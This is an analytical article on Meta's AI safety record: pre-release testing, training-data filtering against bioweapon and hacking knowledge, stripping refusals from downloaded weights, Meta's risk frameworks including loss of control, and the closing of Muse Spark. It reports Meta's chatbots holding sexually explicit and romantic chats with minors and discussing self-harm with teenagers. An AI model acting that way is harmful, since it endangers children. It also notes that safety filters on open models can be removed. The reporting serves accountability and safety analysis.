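Since anyone can skip the filters on a downloaded model, the last reliable time to make it safer is before release. Meta tested whether the largest version of Llama 3.1 would help attackers more than the internet already did, and found no meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons or in its cyberattack tests. These are the right sort of tests for an open model, but Meta did not say in its announcement whether the testers had first removed the model's refusals, as a determined attacker would. If they hadn't, the results may partly reflect the model's willingness to answer rather than its knowledge. Meta uses such results to help decide whether to withhold a model.

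Another approach is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that an attacker has less to recover. Meta took steps to keep child sexual abuse material out of Llama 3.1's training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper, Anthony and colleagues (2025) tested the approach for biological weapons by training models from scratch on filtered text. The models resisted long attempts to teach them the missing knowledge, and the filtering did little harm to their other abilities. But the models could still use dangerous information supplied with a question, so an attacker with the right documents could get around the filtering.

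The Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model. This lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model scored 33%, so the filtering undid only about a sixth of the improvement. Hacking is probably harder to filter out than biology because so much of it is ordinary programming, which nobody wants to remove. Filtering is still one of the few safeguards that stay with the weights after a download, and Meta could have used it more widely without giving up open release.

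### Children and teenagers

Markey (2023) wrote to Zuckerberg on 27 September, the day Meta launched its chatbots, asking the company to hold them back until it understood their effects on young people. The Wall Street Journal had just reported that Meta planned dozens of chatbots, including "sassy" ones, to attract younger users. Markey feared that young people would spend more time on Meta's apps, give up more personal information and fail to recognise advertising in a friendly conversation.

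Meta did not pause, and Kevin Martin, its vice president for North American policy, replied a week after Markey's deadline. Markey had asked Meta to share any research on how chatbots affected young people socially and emotionally and, if it had none, to explain why. Martin cited no research and gave no explanation, but he listed Meta's safeguards: a minimum age of 13, a guide for teenagers, notices to parents when their child first used an AI, and regular retraining to keep the features suitable for everyone 13 and older.

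A child psychiatrist was also worried, telling Fortune (2023) that children might give a chatbot's opinion extra weight if they thought Tom Brady really held it. Meta said it was adding visible markers so that teenagers would know they were talking to an AI.

By April 2025, Wall Street Journal reporters posing as minors had spent several months testing Meta's chatbots and had drawn them into sexually explicit conversations, including in the voices of the wrestler John Cena and the actor Kristen Bell. *Meta’s AI Chatbots Using Celebrities’ Voices Had Explicit Chats With Reporters* (Jackson, 2025) summarises the findings. Meta called the tests "so manufactured" that they were hypothetical. It had a point, because tests designed to make a system fail don't show how often it fails for ordinary users. But an employee had warned colleagues that the AI would break its rules "within a few prompts",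 even with a user who claimed to be 13. That is hard to reconcile with Meta's suggestion that people had to spend hours manipulating its products.

According to the Journal, Meta had loosened the limits on some adult characters after users found the chatbots boring. After the tests, Meta restricted romantic role-play to adults, but the Journal found that minors could still get around the restriction fairly easily.

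In August 2025 Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to flirt or engage in romantic role-play with minors. That month, 44 attorneys general warned AI companies about child safety and singled out Meta, according to Particle.news' *44 Attorneys General Warn AI Companies Over Child Safety Failures*. A better filter would not have solved this problem, because a filter enforces a company's rules, and here the rules themselves were wrong.

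Cox oversaw the AI group during the April tests but no longer did by the time Reuters published. None of these accounts attributes the internal rules, or the decision to loosen the characters' limits, to him personally. But he was the executive in charge of the products for most of that time, and in his two long interviews he does not discuss how the chatbots should treat minors.

In October 2025, Meta said parents would be able to turn off their children's private chats with AI characters, according to Ortutay (2025) in *With half of teens regularly turning to AI companions*. Communicate Online's *Meta halts AI chatbot interactions for teens amid child safety scrutiny* reported that Meta also acknowledged having let its chatbots discuss self-harm, suicide, disordered eating and romance with teenagers. On 23 January 2026, Meta announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to the characters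 worldwide until a new version was ready, according to Reuters' *Meta halts teens’ access to AI characters globally* (2026).

Fortune (2026) noted that the announcement came days before a trial in New Mexico over claims that Meta's platforms exposed children to sexual exploitation. The suspension also covered people who said they were adults but whom Meta suspected, based on its software, of being teenagers. Engadget's *Meta is temporarily pulling teens' access from its AI chatbot characters* reported that all of them could still use the main assistant.

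Because Meta hosts the characters, it could withdraw them from teenagers everywhere, but it did so almost 28 months after Markey asked for a pause.

In April 2026 Meta began showing parents the topics their teenagers had discussed with AI inside its apps, and in October it extended this to the separate Meta AI app. Parents who turn on supervision see the past seven days' topics but not the conversations, according to Hutchinson's *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* (2026). Since July, Meta has also alerted parents in four countries when a chat suggests their child may be considering suicide or self-harm. Software flags the conversation and a person reviews it before Meta sends the alert, according to ABC News' *Meta says it will alert parents if teen AI chats suggest suicide* (2026).

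All of this depends on Meta knowing who is a child. Cox's son was three years under the minimum age when he talked to Meta AI about druids. This wasn't alarming, because his father was in the car and had opened the app for him. But if Cox was using his own account, Meta would have had good reason to treat the boy as an adult.

In August 2026 Meta settled with 52 attorneys general for about $18 billion over teenagers' use of Facebook and Instagram. Meta (2026) listed daily time limits, a night-time block and stronger age checks among the terms, but nothing about chatbots. Whitford and Miller (2026), in *AI chatbots offer next front for US state AGs following Meta settlement*, expected the states to pursue chatbots next. Phil Weiser, Colorado's attorney general, said the same day that AI chatbots "pose a comparable concern".

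## Llama 4, Cox's loss of the AI division and Meta's closed models

Cox told investors what he hoped Llama 4 would do a month before Meta released it. Less than three months after the release, he no longer ran the teams that had built it. A year after the release, Meta launched a new flagship model without releasing its weights.

### What Cox wanted from Llama 4

On 5 March 2025, in the interview transcribed as *Meta at Morgan Stanley Conference*, Cox said Meta had finished pre-training the smaller Llama 4 model. Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of raw data. His main goal was to make very small models that matched the intelligence of the largest Llama 3 model and ran quickly and cheaply on a device or a single server. Llama 4 also had to reason, or work through a problem in steps before answering, and use tools such as a web browser. He also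 wanted it to handle speech directly, instead of the usual method of turning a user's speech into text for the model and its answer back into speech.

Cox gave paperwork as his example of work for an AI agent, according to NBC Washington's *Meta product chief says Llama 4 will power AI agents*. He said that people spend a lot of time typing things from an image into a computer, and that software that understood the images could do it for them.

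The two models that Meta released on 5 April met Cox's goal of running on a single server, but not his goal of running on small devices. Maverick can run on one server of Nvidia H100 chips, according to Meta's launch post. Scout, the smaller model, has 109 billion weights. Even at half a byte per weight, it takes up about 55 gigabytes, which fits on one powerful data-centre chip but not on a phone or an ordinary laptop.

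Both models accept images, so they could read a receipt. But the model card in Microsoft's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct* lists only text and images as inputs and only text and code as outputs, so anyone who wanted to talk to Llama 4 still needed separate software to convert the speech.

Neither was a reasoning model. The day before the launch, The Information had reported that Meta had delayed Llama 4 because it fell short of the company's expectations, particularly in reasoning and maths. According to Jaiswal's (2025) summary in *Meta releases new AI model Llama 4*, Meta also worried that the model was worse than OpenAI's at humanlike voice conversation. Cox had listed both reasoning and speech in March, so he was probably describing abilities his teams were already struggling to deliver.

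### The LMArena entry and Behemoth

SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Meta still called the models "best in class" for combining different kinds of data. Al-Dahle, Cox's head of generative AI, wrote in a launch post reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison that Maverick beat OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on many tests. He added that "an experimental chat version" had scored 1417 on LMArena.

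LMArena is a website where people ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer. It turns the votes into chess-style ratings, so that a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their contests. Maverick ranked second overall with a score of 1417.

But developers couldn't download the version that had earned that result. LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised its entry to appeal to human voters. When the site tested the version whose weights Meta had actually released, it came 32nd. Al-Dahle's post had partly disclosed the difference by saying "experimental", but the number was still misleading in an announcement to developers.

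Scout also did poorly in a test by the fiction site Fiction.live. It answered only about one in six questions correctly on stories of 120,000 tokens (pieces of text), little more than 1% of the 10 million tokens Meta said it could take in at once. Meta blamed software bugs during the rollout for the uneven quality that had been reported, according to Particle.news' *Meta’s AI Chief Says Open‑Source Playbook Hit a Wall for Frontier Models*.

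Critics went further and accused Meta of manipulating its test results, which Meta denied (Weiss, 2026, *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark*). Yann LeCun, who had by then left Meta, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the team had used different versions of the model for different tests, and that Zuckerberg had lost confidence in everyone involved. LeCun had worked in FAIR, not in the group that built Llama 4, so he may not have known every detail, but the LMArena entry is at least one clear case of what he described. Nothing public connects Cox personally with the choice of that entry.

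The episode also supports Cox's argument that open models are easier to audit. Outsiders could expose the gap between the two versions of Maverick because they had the weights of one. A company that only hosts its model can change it and leave no one else able to run the old version.

Meta never released Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model. According to *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent summary of what Meta had published, the company used it to train the smaller models through distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate the answers of a large one. Cox also hoped to use distillation to get the intelligence of big models into small ones. Zuckerberg said Behemoth would be the world's highest-performing base model, but it was still in training in April. In May The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had postponed its release to the autumn or later because engineers were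 struggling to improve it enough.

Cox gave the keynote at LlamaCon on 29 April alongside Manohar Paluri, a vice president of AI, and Angela Fan, a research scientist, according to the programme in Engadget's *LlamaCon 2025 live* (2025). The main news for developers was an API for using Llama on Meta's servers. Meta also announced safety tools, but neither Behemoth nor a reasoning model. The API made Llama easier to try, and developers could still take the weights and run them elsewhere. It also gave Meta the beginnings of a business selling access to models, which it did not have when Cox defended giving them away in 2024.

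### How the AI teams left Cox

On 27 May Cox split the AI organisation in two. Connor Hayes took charge of AI products, including the Meta AI assistant and AI Studio, while Al-Dahle and Amir Frenkel jointly led AGI Foundations, which covered Llama and work on reasoning, multimedia and voice. Cox wrote that he wanted to give each organisation "more ownership" and make the teams less dependent on one another. No executive left and nobody lost a job, according to Axios, although Meta was losing important researchers to rivals at the time.

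Five weeks later, on 30 June, Zuckerberg replaced this arrangement with Meta Superintelligence Labs, which took in both of Cox's new teams and FAIR. He put it under Alexandr Wang, the 28-year-old founder of Scale AI, a company that prepares data for training AI. Wang had joined Meta as part of a $14.3 billion deal with Scale. Goldman (2025) reports in *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta's entire AI org* that Nat Friedman, a former head of GitHub, came to run AI products and applied research, and that the announcement named 11 researchers hired from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

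Cox lost the AI teams between 27 May, when he was still reorganising them, and 30 June. CNBC's *From Llamas to Avocados* (2025) reported, citing anonymous people with knowledge of the matter, that he no longer oversaw the GenAI unit "after the botched release" of Llama 4. The dates and LeCun's account are consistent with that report. Digitimes, retelling the story, linked Cox's loss of the division to Meta's move away from open source, whereas CNBC attributed both the shake-up and Zuckerberg's change of mind about openness to the failure of Llama 4. There is no good evidence that Cox lost the division because he had defended open weights.

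On 19 August Wang divided the new organisation into four groups, according to ETCentric's *Meta Superintelligence Labs Continues to Restructure Groups* and CNBC. Wang led TBD Lab (for "to be determined"), which builds the large language models. FAIR continued as the long-term research group, Friedman ran products and applied research, and a fourth group handled infrastructure. The restructuring ended AGI Foundations, which Cox had created 12 weeks earlier.

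In late 2025 Cox and Bosworth wanted Wang's team to concentrate on using Facebook and Instagram data to train a model that would improve Meta's feeds and advertising. Wang argued that Meta had to catch up with OpenAI and Google before working on products, according to Tan in *Meta’s new AI superstars are chafing against the rest of the company*. Tan described a growing division between Wang's highly paid recruits, who worked in a separate space beside Zuckerberg's office, and Zuckerberg's longtime executives.

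Both sides had reasonable arguments. Meta makes its money from advertising, and analysts told Fortune (2025) that investors mainly wanted better products that would sell more ads. But Llama 4 had just shown that a weak model is worth little to developers, and a company that trains its model narrowly for feeds may fall further behind in everything else. Cox had taken a similar position in March, when he said that the most important use of Llama was Meta's own, in Meta AI.

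Cox remains chief product officer. In June 2026, his Meta biography still listed the AI organisations among his responsibilities. This looks out of date, because Meta's safety rules from April 2026 give Wang, the chief AI officer, authority over testing and deploying its most advanced models. Cox does not seem to have commented publicly on losing the division or on Meta's decision to close its leading model.

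### Which risks would stop a release

While Cox still ran the AI teams, Meta had adopted rules for when it would withhold a model. The Frontier AI Framework (Meta, 2025), in force from 3 February, covered catastrophic risks from cyberattacks and from chemical and biological weapons. Meta first listed outcomes it wanted to prevent, then described "threat scenarios", or ways someone might cause them. In one scenario, an AI could carry out an entire break-in to a well-defended company's network without human help. Testers then had to judge how much a given model would help someone carry out these scenarios.

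In April 2026, Meta replaced this with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which added a third area, the loss of human control over AI.

| Risk level | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | The model would make a threat scenario possible that nothing else does, and Meta can't reduce the risk. Stop development. | Developing the model further could substantially contribute to a scenario, or deploying it could make one uniquely possible. Continue only if the risk is acceptable. |
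| High | The model helps significantly with a scenario but does not make it possible. Do not release. | Deploying the model could substantially contribute to a scenario. Deploy only with safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower. |
| Moderate | No significant help. Release. | No substantial contribution. Deploy. |

Under the first framework, a "high" rating was enough to bar release. The new wording changes little in practice at that level, though it sounds more permissive, because the 2025 rules also required Meta to reduce a high-risk model to moderate risk, after which Meta could release it. The change at the critical level is larger, since permission to continue under conditions replaced "stop development".

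The new rules are stricter in one respect. The 2025 framework covered only outcomes that people could not already achieve "with existing tools and resources". Read literally, this excluded any harm that a rival's released model already made possible. The 2026 version compares the outcome with what people could do without general-purpose AI, so Meta can no longer excuse a dangerous release by pointing out that a Chinese model or an earlier Llama offers the same help.

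Both versions depend heavily on judgement. Meta admitted in 2025 that the science of evaluation was not robust enough to measure exactly how much a model helps an attacker, and it left the final assessment to senior decision-makers. In 2026 it identified them as the chief AI officer and a director of alignment and risk who reports to that officer. As chief AI officer, Wang is responsible both for catching up with OpenAI and Google and for deciding whether the models meant to do so are safe enough to deploy. But Meta promised to publish a risk report for every frontier release, which should make a bad decision easier to spot.

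### Why Muse Spark stayed closed

Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model from Wang's organisation, on 8 April 2026. In a technical post quoted by Fortune (2026), Meta said the model matched Llama 4 Maverick's capabilities with less than a tenth of the computing power. Muse Spark was immediately available in the Meta AI app and website, but outside companies could use it only through a private API preview. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) said the company hoped to "open-source future versions". It also described the model as "purpose-built for Meta's products", which sounds closer to Cox and Bosworth's side of their argument with Wang than to his.

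Neither that post nor Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), published the same day, explained why the weights were closed. The second said that tests had shown strong safeguards in every risk category, and that Muse Spark was not autonomous enough to be hard to control.

Wang later gave a reason on Bloomberg Tech. According to telecomlive, he said the model had "triggered some high risk areas in the course of early training", particularly biological risk. He added that other laboratories were running into the same problem.

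This is compatible with Meta's claim that its safeguards were strong. If filters stop nearly all of a model's dangerous answers, the model may count as moderate risk while Meta hosts it, but the original high risk returns once the weights are public. Meta's framework tests models before adding safeguards, which is the right way to detect this risk. Cox had conceded in 2024 that there were arguments for this kind of danger near the frontier.

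However, Meta's commercial reasons for closing the model came first. CNBC reported that by July 2025 leaders of the new labs already preferred a more powerful closed model, although a spokesperson said Meta's position on open source was unchanged. That month Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Some employees were also upset that DeepSeek's R1 had used parts of Llama's architecture. In December Bloomberg's *Inside Meta’s Tilt From Open Source Toward Make-Money AI Model* (2025) reported that Zuckerberg was turning the company towards a paid model, code-named Avocado, which might be closed so that Meta could sell access to it. Avocado was very probably Muse Spark, since Meta expected to release it the following spring.

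*Life After Llama*, a commentary on the launch, described the API preview as a move to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for business customers, and called the change a significant loss for developers, many of whom had built projects on Llama. Wang's safety reason may well be true, but Meta would probably have kept its best model closed for a while even if the biological tests had found nothing.

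### Open weights, one step behind

Meta returned to open weights in August 2026 with the small Muse Glimmer models. On 15 October it published the weights of a much larger model, described in Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). This model has 816 billion weights, of which it uses 42 billion on each piece of text, and Meta says it can run on Apple's most powerful desktop computers. Cox had wanted people to have strong models on their own machines, though probably not models with seven times as many weights as Scout.

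In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (2026), the researcher Nathan Lambert called it the strongest American open model "by quite some margin". He wrote that without it and another new American model, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one. He thought the two releases had cut the gap roughly in half. Even with this success, Meta had lost a lot of ground since Cox spoke in 2024, when Llama set the standard for open models.

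By then Meta was keeping the more advanced Muse Wonder proprietary, Kitson (2026) reported in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. In September it had also declined to say whether it would open Muse Spark 1.3, according to Constantin (2026) in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*. The technology writer M.G. Siegler had expected something like this when Meta's plans first leaked, pointing out that Google and OpenAI already kept their best models closed and released less capable open ones later.

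If biological risk kept the first Muse Spark closed, as Wang said, Meta needed a protection for October's Muse Spark Open that still works after people download the model, such as filtered training data. Meta's framework requires it to update its published risk report when a model moves from closed deployment to open release. That report would be most useful if it included a test of what the model does after someone has tried to train away its refusals.
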